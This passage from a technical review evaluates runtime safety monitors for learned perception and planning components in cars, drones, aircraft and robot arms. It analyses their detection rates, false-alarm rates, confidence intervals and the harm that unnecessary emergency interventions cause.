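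The simulated tests included 100 nominal scenarios with clear visibility and ordinary traffic, and 100 challenging ones. The challenging scenarios varied the rain, fog and sun angle, and partly hid pedestrians behind street furniture. The detector broke its requirement in 31 of the challenging runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these, or 93.5%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the nominal runs.

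In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover the error. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that a true pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it has the true class of every object, but a car would need another source, such as a second sensor, to detect the error.

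The detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the same requirement defines both a failure and an alarm. In one caught case, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered, but the detector never lost the pedestrian. This counts as a real fault under the written requirement, but if the requirement were to avoid collisions, braking there might well have been a false alarm. A second case was clearly more serious, because glare from a low sun made the detector miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row.

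### What 29 of 31 and zero of 100 can support

FAME caught 29 of 31 faults, and a test with so few faults leaves a wide range of possible detection rates. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 78.6% to 99.2%. A monitor with a true rate of 78.6% would catch 29 or more of 31 faults only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.2% would catch 29 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. FAME might therefore miss fewer than one fault in a hundred or more than one in five.

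If the true false-alarm rate per run is *p*, the chance of no false alarm in 100 independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives *p* = 3.6%, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval that Yang and Wang report. When engineers need only an upper limit, they often use a one-sided 95% bound, which sets the chance to 0.05 and gives 3.0%. This bound is approximately 3/*n* for *n* runs without a false alarm, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such runs.

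A limit of 3.6% per run is not very reassuring for a car. If each run lasted 30 seconds, that rate would mean a false alarm every 14 minutes in ordinary traffic. The detector was 99% reliable in the nominal scenarios. If that means it failed in one of the 100 runs, only 99 runs could have produced a false alarm, and the limit rises to 3.7%.

Frames can't be counted as independent trials to get a tighter limit, because consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same light. If one frame causes no alarm, the next probably won't either. At 20 frames a second, 100 runs of 30 seconds contain 60,000 frames, and zero alarms would put the limit at 0.006% per frame if the frames were independent.

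This effect is strong in the EvoEye results. On the highway test, the 5% threshold produced false alarms on about 7% of safe frames. If frames were independent, the chance of a 434-frame run having no alarm would be 0.93⁴³⁴, which is practically zero. Yet eight of the 50 safe runs had none, because the alarms came in clusters. The run is therefore a better unit for the interval, though even runs are only partly independent if one program generates them all from a few templates.

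A confidence interval also applies only to the kind of scenario the testers sampled. The 100 nominal runs do not measure false alarms in rain, fog or glare that the detector handles well. The challenging set contained 69 such runs, in which the detector met its requirement, but the paper does not report how many had an alarm. If the monitor had raised an alarm in 20 of them, its false-alarm rate in hard conditions would be 29% and its precision there 59%. Even with no alarms, the upper confidence limit on that false-alarm rate would be 5.2%.

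The true number may well be small, since the monitor checks nearly the same rule that defines a failure. The cell matters more if the requirement is about how the car behaves, because brief drops in confidence would then often be harmless.

### TRIM: deciding from several laser scans

A monitor can learn directly from a sequence of frames instead of waiting for three alarms in a row. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests this on a detector that finds road users in scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The data come from real roads, but they are fixed recordings, so no car reacts to the alarms.

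The data come from NuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes labelled twice a second. The test set has 6,019 frames from 150 scenes. A frame contains a fault if the detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user counts as missed unless the detector places it within three metres of its true position. By this definition, 918 frames (15%) contain a fault.

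TRIM calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of each channel (one grid of values) in the detector's internal activations. A small network takes these statistics from four consecutive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, as input. Using the detector's confidence instead did worse than chance, probably because frames with missed objects also tend to contain more easy-to-detect objects.

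Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The false-alarm rate remained high at every useful detection rate, as the table shows for the four-frame version. The counts and precision in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Faulty frames caught | False-alarm rate | Good frames with an alarm, of 5,101 | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,219 | 27% |
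| 80% | 50.2% | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 3,872 | 18% |

At a detection rate of 95%, the single-frame version had a false-alarm rate of 81.8%, so the extra frames removed about 300 false alarms and left nearly 3,900. Precision was 18%, compared with 15% for random alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend combining TRIM with other signals rather than using it as an alarm on its own.

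Longer sequences helped little. With a larger set of activations, the AUROC stayed between 0.692 and 0.697 for sequences of two to eight frames. The monitor predicted faults half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones, but this may be because a missed car often stays missed in the next frame. The experiments did not measure how long before the start of a fault an alarm would come.

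The small improvement may also not hold on other roads. The published spread of ±0.003 in the AUROC comes from training the monitor three times and testing it each time on the same 150 scenes. The AUROC was 0.736 on a different set of 140 scenes, which was used to select the monitor's settings. The gap of 0.032 between the two sets is larger than the gain of 0.018 from using several frames, although part of the gap may come from having chosen the settings on those 140 scenes. Resampling whole scenes and comparing both versions of the monitor on each resample would show whether the gain depends on a few scenes.

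## Emergency braking and emergency landing: the harm done by an unnecessary intervention

The driving tests in the previous section counted every false alarm equally, regardless of what happened next. But an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash, and a drone that rejects a good landing site may have to use a worse one. Guerin and colleagues designed the general forms of Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost to include such consequences, and tried them on a simulated car and on images from a drone.

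### Safety and mission rewards

The general definitions use two rewards for every time step. The safety reward is low when something dangerous happens, such as a collision with a pedestrian. The mission reward measures progress on the task, such as driving along the road. The safety total *S* and the mission total *M* are the sums of these rewards from the current step to the end of the run.

Testers then compare three versions of the system: the learned component alone ("bare"), the component with its monitor ("monitored"), and an imaginary component that never makes a mistake ("perfect").

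- Safety Gain = average of *S*(monitored) − *S*(bare)
- Residual Hazard = average of *S*(perfect) − *S*(monitored)
- Availability Cost = average of *M*(bare) − *M*(monitored)

The averages cover all conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) and weight each by how often it occurs. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to *S*(perfect) − *S*(bare), which is all the danger that the component's errors create. If a missed fault scores 0 for safety, a false alarm scores 0 for the mission and everything else scores 1, the definitions reduce to the shares of cases used so far.

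Unlike a share of faults caught, the general Safety Gain can be negative, which happens whenever the fallback is, on average, more dangerous than leaving the component alone.

Nobody can calculate every possible consequence of one output of a pedestrian detector, so testers have to estimate the total effect from a limited set of labelled cases. Guerin and colleagues warn that these estimates contain assumptions about the system that researchers often don't check.

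### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In the first case, a car in the CARLA simulator drives along a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A YOLOv5 network draws boxes around pedestrians, and the car stops if a box overlaps a danger zone in front of the car.

The car stops if either of the monitor's two checks raises an alarm. The first check raises one if the image contrast falls below a limit, which can indicate fog or a blurred lens. The second raises one if the boxes in consecutive frames are inconsistent, for example because a box suddenly appears in front of the car.

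The researchers ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare, missing blocks of pixels and swapped colour channels. They applied most of the faults at several strengths and scored the monitor in two ways.

| What the score counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
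| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first row describes a fairly good monitor. It caught 76% of the detector's errors with a false-alarm rate of 9%, and 74% of its alarms were real. The second row shows that about eight of the 53 runs (15%) would have ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented about four of those accidents, but it also eliminated 80% of the driving.

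Availability Cost is much higher in the second row because one alarm ends the run. A single false alarm at frame 44 of 220 counts as one bad frame (0.5%) in the first score, but in the second it loses the remaining 176 frames (80% of the run). A correct alarm can lose just as many. If the detector makes an error while no pedestrian is near the car, the alarm counts as a caught fault in the first score but only as lost driving in the second.

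The safety result is also weaker than "half the accidents prevented" suggests. If the car had stayed parked in a random 80% of the runs, it would have lost no more driving than it did with the monitor, and it would have avoided six or seven of the eight accidents on average. With so few accidents, the monitor's worse result could be luck, since random parking would prevent four or fewer about 6% of the time, but the experiment gives no evidence that the monitor stopped the car at the right moments.

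These figures assume that the simulated car stops instantly, from one frame to the next. A real car braking at 7.5 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it might still have had some of the accidents counted as prevented. The simulated car also never restarts. If it could drive on after 20 frames, a false alarm would take up 9% of the run instead of most of it.

In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) used more realistic brakes, which respond after 0.2 seconds and then take time to reach full force. Their monitor uses its own lidar to check for objects in the car's planned path. They replayed each encounter both without braking and with braking at the first possible moment, and left out crashes that even the earliest braking could not prevent.

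When a small object crossed the car's path, the monitor braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and in 799 of 71,497 safe runs (1.1%). No intervention caused a collision, but the simulation contained only the car and one object, so nothing could have hit the car from behind.

### Counting only the dangerous errors

Testers can make part of this change without a simulator by counting only the errors that matter for safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for a network that finds objects in dashboard-camera images. It scores several monitors first on every image with a missed object, then only on images where the network missed a stopped car ahead.

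One monitor, a simple statistical classifier, raised an alarm on 39% of the images. When every missed object counted as a fault, 47% of these alarms were real, compared with 0.6% when only hazardous misses counted. The narrower definition raised the monitor's Availability Cost from 0.21 to 0.39. The rates correspond to about 13 hazardous images out of roughly 2,285, and the monitor flagged five of the 13. Flagging 39% of the images at random would also find five on average.

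The monitor was no better than chance under either count. Its alarm precision of 47% sounds respectable because the network makes many harmless errors.

### A drone that has to land

A car can usually reach a safe state by stopping, but a drone that has lost its navigation over a city cannot.

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) analyses the risks of a 7-kilogram drone that delivers emergency equipment such as defibrillators. It rates outcomes from 1 (no effect) to 5 (several deaths). Hitting people on the ground rates 4, and a parachute reduces this to 2. Causing a road accident rates 5 with or without a parachute, because even a slowly falling drone can make cars crash. The usual fallback of stopping the motors and opening a parachute on the spot can therefore kill several people.

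The landing system in Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, looks for a safer landing site in a single picture taken from about 50 metres up. A network labels every pixel as road, building, tree, low vegetation or one of four other categories. Labelling the picture at full resolution takes about a minute, so the system shrinks it first. It then picks out circular sites that contain no road, car or building and ranks them by hazard. It treats low vegetation as safer than trees, which may hide something underneath, and sites far from a road as safer than those close to one.

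The monitor runs the same network at full resolution on a small patch around the best site. If it finds a forbidden pixel, it rejects the site and checks the next one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

Guerin and colleagues tested the monitor on 420 images: 70 originals and five altered versions of each, with changed brightness, fog, motion blur or one of two kinds of sensor fault. When they scored the monitor on whether it rejected unsafe landing sites, its Safety Gain was 0.805 and its Residual Hazard was 0.195. When they scored the site that the drone would finally use, Safety Gain was 0.108 and Residual Hazard was 0.212.

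The two gains are on different scales. The fuller results in the landing study show that 0.805 is the monitor's average detection rate, which is a share of the unsafe sites only. About 43% of the candidate sites were unsafe, so the gain as a share of all sites would be about 0.35. A fairer comparison is the fraction of the hazard that the monitor removed, which was 80% by the first score and 34% by the second (0.108 out of 0.320).

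The remaining gap comes mainly from false alarms. The first score doesn't count them, and Availability Cost doesn't apply, because an emergency landing has no mission to delay. But each good site the monitor rejects leaves the drone with fewer places to land, and sometimes the parachute is its only remaining option.

The landing study tested a stricter monitor that also rejects a site when the network's classification of pixels is uncertain between a safe category, such as tree, and a dangerous one, such as road. In the table, the safety gain is the average reduction in the hazard of the chosen site, on a scale from 0 to 1.

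| Images | Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Full resolution | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Unaltered | Stricter | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 |
| Shifted pixels | Full resolution | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | Stricter | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 |
| Changed brightness | Full resolution | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | Stricter | 93.0% | 25.1% | 0.164 |
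| Motion blur | Full resolution | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
| Motion blur | Stricter | 96.6% | 53.7% | 0.016 |

On the images with shifted pixels, the stricter monitor rejected more of the unsafe sites but lost more than half of the safety gain. Motion blur produced the highest detection rates and the lowest gains, because the monitors also rejected half of the safe sites. On the brightness images, however, the stricter monitor did slightly better. Each row is based on only 70 images, so differences of about 0.02 may not mean much.

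A monitor can also slow the search for a landing site. A third monitor ran the network ten times with random neurons switched off and measured how much the answers varied. On unaltered images it took 35 seconds instead of two, and its choice of sites was hardly any better. According to the landing study, a long search can itself be dangerous, since the drone may lose power or meet other aircraft.

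### When a monitor lowers total harm

Emergency braking and emergency landing involve the same trade-off. Let *p* be the share of cases with a real fault, *m* the share of faults the monitor misses, and *f* its false-alarm rate. An unhandled fault does harm *H*, and each use of the fallback does harm *h*.

Without the monitor, the average harm per case is *pH*. With it, there are three sources of harm:

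- missed faults, which contribute *pmH*
- caught faults, where the fallback replaces the accident, which contribute *p*(1 − *m*)*h*
- false alarms, which contribute (1 − *p*)*fh*

Subtracting these from *pH* shows that the monitor lowers total harm only if

*p*(1 − *m*)(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)*fh*.

The left side is the harm avoided by catching faults, and the right side is the harm added by false alarms. Dividing both sides by the total number of alarms simplifies the condition to alarm precision being greater than *h*/*H*. If the fallback does a hundredth of the harm of an accident, more than one alarm in a hundred has to be real.

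Suppose an accident does 100 units of harm, an emergency stop does 1, and the monitor is the hypothetical one from the first section, with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Harm in 10,000 runs | 10 faults | 1 fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 1,000 | 100 |
| Missed faults | 100 | 10 |
| Stops for real faults | 9 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 499.5 | 500 |
| Total with the monitor | 608.5 | 511 |

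The monitor reduces total harm by 39% when there are ten faults but makes it five times worse when there is one, even though the monitor and the fallback are the same in both cases. An engineer who improves the component may therefore have to make the monitor less sensitive or remove it. In the second column, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.9% for the monitor to help.

The condition treats all accidents as equally harmful and assumes that a stop does the same harm whether or not there was a fault. *h* can include lost service if someone puts a price on it. For robot arms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do the whole calculation in lost time.

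The drone is a difficult case because *h* is so close to *H*. On the hazard scale, a site with a road, car or building scores 1. On unaltered images, the complete system's sites scored 0.646 lower on average than the spot where the parachute would have opened, so that spot must have averaged at least 0.646. If every rejection led straight to the parachute and good sites were harmless, alarm precision would have to exceed 65% for the monitor to help. The full-resolution monitor reached 81% on unaltered images but only 57% with motion blur. It still helped slightly with blur, probably because the drone could often move on to another good site.

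### How much harm does an unnecessary stop do?

The values of *H* and *h* are the weakest part of the calculation, because researchers often invent them. In the car simulation, a frame with a collision scores −1 for safety and all other frames score 0, so an unnecessary stop does no physical harm by definition. The drone researchers chose the relative hazards of trees and vegetation themselves and note that other applications might need different values.

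Poorly chosen scoring rules can favour a monitor that brakes unnecessarily. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated driving challenge. An early version of its braking rule triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but also in 29 of 46 clean runs. The challenge does not penalise a car for being hit from behind, and it gives full marks for covering 80% of the reference distance. The paper acknowledges that these rules reward cautious braking, and that causing rear-end collisions would be a severe hazard on a real road.

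When the harms of a collision and an unnecessary stop are unknown, engineers can calculate how much worse the collision would have to be for a monitor to lower total harm. If one run in 1,000 would end in a collision, the early GatedVLA rule would lower total harm only if a collision did more than about 680 times the harm of an unnecessary stop. For the monitor from Pan and colleagues, the ratio is about 16. The two tests used different traffic, so the ratios can't be used to rank the rules, but they show how much each rule depends on unnecessary stops doing little harm.

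For cars, accident data can provide an estimate of *h*. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions, treats unnecessary automatic braking as a hazard. In the standard's example, such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is cautious because most unnecessary stops don't lead to a crash.

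The standard also allows a finer estimate, which multiplies three probabilities: that braking could cause harm in the situation, that nobody can then prevent the crash, and that the crash is severe enough to count. Suppose another car is close behind in one in five stops, its driver fails to react in time in one in 20 of those, and one in ten of the resulting crashes injures someone. An unnecessary stop then causes 0.001 injuries on average. If each unhandled collision injures one person, *H* is 1,000 times *h*, and even the early GatedVLA rule passes. In dense traffic, with a car close behind in four in five stops, the ratio falls to 250 and the rule fails.

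The harm done by an emergency stop depends on where it happens. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway, and that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction. Even if its error rates stayed the same, a monitor that reduces harm on quiet streets could increase it on a highway.

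US regulators have set a limit on how hard a car may brake unnecessarily. For most light vehicles built from September 2029, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires two tests at 80 km/h, one driving over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks and the other passing between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce in either test. Weaker false braking passes, which makes sense if gentle braking rarely causes a crash. But both tests are run in daylight on a dry track without rain or fog, so they cannot provide the false-alarm rate that the harm calculation needs.

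## Flight tests: monitors on real aircraft

All the intervention counts so far come from simulators or recorded data. Real flights have problems that simulators often leave out, such as a radio link that fades for a minute or a battery gauge that needs calibrating. But in a flight test, testers can't let a learned component crash the aircraft to find out whether an alarm was justified.

### A drone that looks for people on a landing pad

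*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a German Aerospace Center test of a camera system meant to keep air taxis from landing on a pad where somebody is standing. The researchers tested it on a six-rotor drone. The learned component is YOLOv7-tiny, a small object-detection network that draws a box around each person it finds. They trained it on aerial photographs and on images from their own earlier flights.

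One monitor checks whether the drone is within the operational design domain (ODD). It has four parts.

| Sub-monitor | Permitted range | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | People cover fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | −10° to 10° from vertical | Tilting the camera changes how people look |
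| Position | Inside set areas of the airfield | The background stays plain |

The researchers chose these limits using the available training images and their engineering judgement. The height check also depends on a stored terrain map, because the satellite receiver gives height above a smooth model of the Earth rather than above the ground.

The second monitor checks for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Like the OOD monitor in the runway study, it compares an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. Separate limits on each property can miss an unusual combination of normal values, so the researchers also used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the four properties vary together.

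In October 2022, the researchers made twelve flights at Cochstedt, a German test centre for uncrewed aircraft. They used mannequins so the drone could fly directly overhead without endangering anyone. They planned six flights within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, mostly at 40 metres and 5 metres per second. Each of the other six broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

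The monitors had no connection to the autopilot. They marked the video that an operator watched on the ground, so the network's answers were still available for images outside the limits.

### How many correct detections did the limits discard?

The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers labelled a random 587 of them by hand and counted 684 mannequins. Across all labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its boxes were correct. On images inside the ODD, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its boxes were correct.

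The limits clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, unlike the landing cone in the runway study, which made little difference to the detector's accuracy. But the 96% describes the detector's boxes, not the monitor's alarms. Torens and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejected or how many mannequins the network found in those images.

The reported percentages still narrow down how many of the 684 mannequins were inside the limits. The network found about 349 mannequins in total. If it found 87% of those inside the limits, at most about 400 were inside. The table shows the results for three possible numbers, counting each mannequin as one case and each one the network missed as a real fault.

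| Measure | 200 inside the limits | 300 inside | 400 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found inside (correct non-intervention) | 174 | 261 | 348 |
| Missed inside (missed fault) | 26 | 39 | 52 |
| Missed outside (fault caught) | 309 | 296 | 283 |
| Found outside (false alarm) | 175 | 88 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Alarm precision | 64% | 77% | over 99% |

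The published figures therefore fit a monitor that discards half of all correct detections as well as one that discards almost none.

If the ODD stands for familiar conditions, the other four cells of the eight-cell table are empty because the researchers sorted the images by the ODD's limits, so every image outside them counts as an alarm and no image inside them does. In service, sensor errors would put some cases in those cells. For example, the plan for the third flight set the height at exactly 20 metres, where a small error could switch the alarm on and off.

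The choice of flights probably also makes the ODD's limits look sharper than they are. Several flights outside the ODD were far outside it, at 80 metres when the limit was 50, or at 45 degrees when it was 10. The researchers planned none at 60 metres or 15 degrees, where the network might still work and false alarms would be more likely.

For the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. In the runway study, a monitor using the same four properties missed most errors under medium frosted blur, so this result may not extend to other kinds of blur.

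Torens and colleagues do not report how well the network found mannequins through the tape, so an alarm on a blurred image could be either a caught fault or a false alarm.

### Two plans for avoiding another aircraft

After the taxiing demonstration, which Collins Aerospace describes as the first phase of its project, Collins and Boeing tested a monitor on a network that plans how to avoid another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes Boeing's planner. The planner learned by trial and error over about a million encounters in a simplified two-dimensional simulator. It produces a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, that goes around the other aircraft and rejoins the original route.

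*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the monitor. When a conflict with another aircraft arises, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path from its broadcast position, and its own aircraft's path under each plan. It then checks whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart, and a selector chooses the network's plan or the backup.

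Cofer lists tests with ordinary encounters from various directions, a deliberately defective network, and a moving weather cell. In another test, the system replanned partway through so that the monitor could assess a longer stretch of the route.

The planner that Osipychev and colleagues describe has no input for weather. Its eight inputs cover the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the direction and distance to the goal and the other aircraft. If Collins used the same version in the weather test, the network could not detect that its route led into a storm, and only the monitor could reject the plan.

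It isn't clear how much of this testing took place in the air. Boeing flew the planner on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a later paper. Cofer names two Boeing aircraft in the system diagram but does not say which tests were flown and which were simulated, or how many interventions occurred. All eight cells therefore lack counts, and even the defective-network test cannot be entered as a caught fault, because no outcome was reported.

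The best-known figure for the planner, a 98% success rate, comes from more than 10,000 simulated encounters without the monitor. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably inevitable. A monitor could raise an alarm in those cases, but switching to the backup plan would not help.

Cofer reports that formal analysis found an error in the network, which does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Nobody introduced this error on purpose, so it would be a harder and more realistic test for the monitor than a deliberately damaged network. Testers could reduce the risk of flying this test by separating the two aircraft by height, so that only their horizontal paths conflict.

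False alarms should be unusually easy to check in this system. If the monitor rejects the network's plan, engineers can compare that plan with the path the other aircraft flew. The comparison is fair as long as the other aircraft doesn't react, which Osipychev and colleagues assume throughout. It also requires that the test aircraft would have followed the rejected plan closely.

### Virtual buildings and a real battery

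NASA flight-tested a monitor on a commercial autopilot rather than a learned component, but the tests show how to create hazards in the air safely. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports 115 flights with small drones at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. In the first 61 flights, the monitor only logged the manoeuvres it would have commanded, while in the other 54 it could command them.

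The researchers flew the drone over an empty test range and added virtual buildings and crowds to the monitor's data. If the drone came within 50 feet (15 metres) of a building, the monitor commanded it to hover. For crowds, the monitor calculated where the drone would fall if it lost control, and the probability of a casualty. Depending on the result, it let the drone continue, sent it to a preset landing site or made it land immediately. If several alarms coincided, the most urgent manoeuvre took priority.

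The researchers entered a constant wind of 8 metres per second into the software rather than damaging the motors to make a loss of control likely. The wind setting raised the estimated risk enough for crowds to trigger alarms.

A relay let the pilot disconnect the monitor from the autopilot. After each intervention, the pilot took over, flew past the hazard and reconnected the monitor, so a single flight could test several hazards. The researchers did not set out to test how well the autopilot carried out each manoeuvre.

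Ancel and colleagues describe two of these flights in detail. The monitor intervened ten times, nine times for virtual buildings or crowds and once for a low battery, which the ground operator confirmed. If the requirement is to avoid these hazards, all ten interventions count as caught faults. The drone also passed some low buildings and sparse crowds without an alarm, but nobody published a count of these correct non-interventions. The table's division between familiar and unfamiliar conditions does not apply here, because the autopilot had no training data.

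*Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) includes short notes on seven more flights. On flight 98, the pilot hovered over the last waypoint expecting the monitor to command a landing, but it never did. The note gives no cause, so the monitor may have missed a fault, or the pilot may have been wrong to expect a landing. On flight 113, the drone twice turned back because it had lost its link to the ground station.

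It can be hard to tell whether the monitor caused a manoeuvre, because the autopilot has its own safety responses. On flight 115, the drone unexpectedly headed for a landing site. Moore and colleagues checked the logs and found that the monitor had recommended no change, while the autopilot had reported a failsafe for a lost ground link. Without those records, they might have counted the manoeuvre as a false alarm by the monitor.

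### What the logged flights revealed

The drone flew on after each alarm in the 61 logged flights, which were a form of shadow running. This makes them the best source on needless manoeuvres. In *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, Ancel, Young and colleagues report the monitor's decisions at seven points of a flight in March 2022. They adjusted the thresholds beforehand so that alarms would occur.

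At one point, the monitor correctly recommended no action when the drone was about 55 feet from a building. That distance was just outside the limit, and the roof would have protected the people inside from a falling drone.

A battery alarm later in the flight was more troublesome. The estimate of remaining battery time still needed calibration, and once it fell below 120 seconds, the monitor kept recommending an immediate landing until the flight ended.

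According to the researchers' decision table, the battery alarm changed the monitor's recommendation at two of the four remaining points. At the other two, the monitor would have recommended an immediate landing anyway because of the danger to the virtual crowd. Where the alarm changed the recommendation, the monitor would otherwise have sent the drone to a set landing site, based on the wind and crowd. Instead it recommended an immediate landing in areas with 20 and 30 virtual people per 100 square metres. If the battery estimate was wrong, the monitor had chosen a more dangerous manoeuvre for no reason.

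NASA found other problems on the ground. The researchers edited recorded flight logs to create 92 combinations of failures and warnings, then replayed them through the risk software. The first pass exposed a design error, which they corrected before repeating all the cases. During this phase, they tested failures of navigation and the pilot's radio link only in these replays.

In the later paper, Ancel and colleagues conclude that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but "did not achieve full validation". The flights showed that the monitor followed its rules, but could not show that those rules would prevent collisions in a city. Unlike a virtual tower, a real one can block satellite signals and disturb the wind.

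### Why flights produce few real faults

Faults that testers did not create are rare. Moore and colleagues applied a separate anomaly detector to recordings of 178 drone flights. The first 55 flights came with brief notes, which recorded problems on only two. At that rate, it would take about 850 flights to collect 31 faults, the number in the FAME pedestrian test.

The planner's 2% failure rate comes from a simulator that started every encounter with the aircraft on converging paths. Even if testers could reproduce those conditions in the air, they would need 149 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At ten minutes per encounter, that is about 25 hours of flying with two aircraft.

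Testers can create faults on purpose, as all three campaigns did in some form. But half of the German flights broke a limit by design, so the alarm precision calculated from them would not apply to an air taxi that almost always stays within its limits.

False alarms are also hard to rule out with so few flights. Even if all 54 of NASA's active flights had been free of false alarms, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 5.4% per flight. At that rate, an operator making 100 flights a day would average about five false alarms a day.

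The correct answer is harder to obtain in a flight test than in a simulator, which records the position of every object automatically. The German researchers had to label images by hand and labeled only 8% of them. When an alarm changes the flight, testers can't repeat the moment in the same wind and light to see what would have happened without the alarm.

The measured precision of NASA's anomaly detector depends heavily on these labels. On the first 55 flights, the detector found both of the noted problems and four other unusual events. Its alarm precision is 33% if none of the four mattered for safety and 100% if all of them did. NASA had planned for experts to separate safety problems from false alarms but lacked the resources. Another 79 flights came without any notes. The detection rate is also uncertain because there were only two known faults. The detector found both, which gives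 an exact 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100%.

Recorded flights can still make simulated tests more realistic. Testers can add faults to real sensor recordings, as NASA did on the ground, and run the same case many times. This works well for checking when an alarm starts, but it can't show what happens after an intervention, because the recorded aircraft keeps flying its original path. Testing the effects of an intervention requires a simulator in which the aircraft responds. Testers can use the flight data to check whether the simulated sensors and radio links behave realistically.

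## Robot arms: how many false alarms an intervention can afford

A simulator, unlike a flight test, can return to the moment of an alarm. In October 2026, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used this in a method called RESCUE, which compares acting on a robot arm's alarms with ignoring them.

The learned components tested are two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the arm's next few movements. A run counts as a real fault if the arm has not finished its task within 220 time steps.

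Both models almost always succeed on the simulated tasks they were trained for, with three failures in 300 runs. To produce more failures, the researchers used the altered tasks that Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *LIBERO-Plus*. These change the position of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the image noise. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 92% with new backgrounds, but to 37% with new starting poses.

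RESCUE ran each model on 481 altered tasks. OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 and π0.5 on 55. Another 300 runs added random errors to OpenVLA-OFT's movements, which caused 138 failures. In total, there were 1,562 runs and 262 failures.

### Restarting a run from a saved state

During each run, the simulator saved the complete state of the scene and the model every 8 or 10 steps. The researchers later restored these states and tried two actions from each one.

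- **Continuing** lets the model carry on as if there had been no alarm.
- **Scripted recovery** freezes the arm, lowers it and releases the object if the last gripper command calls for that, pulls the arm back, and returns control to the model. This takes 20 or 30 steps.

A third action is to stop and reset everything for a new attempt. The researchers calculated the downside of resetting instead of simulating it.

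They added small random errors to the arm's movements after each restart, so that restarts from the same state could end differently. Each state got four restarts, or 16 if the first results were close to the threshold for counting the state as recoverable. In total, they ran 128,340 restarts from 10,083 states. Each restart had only the steps left in the original run, so one from step 100 had 120 steps to finish.

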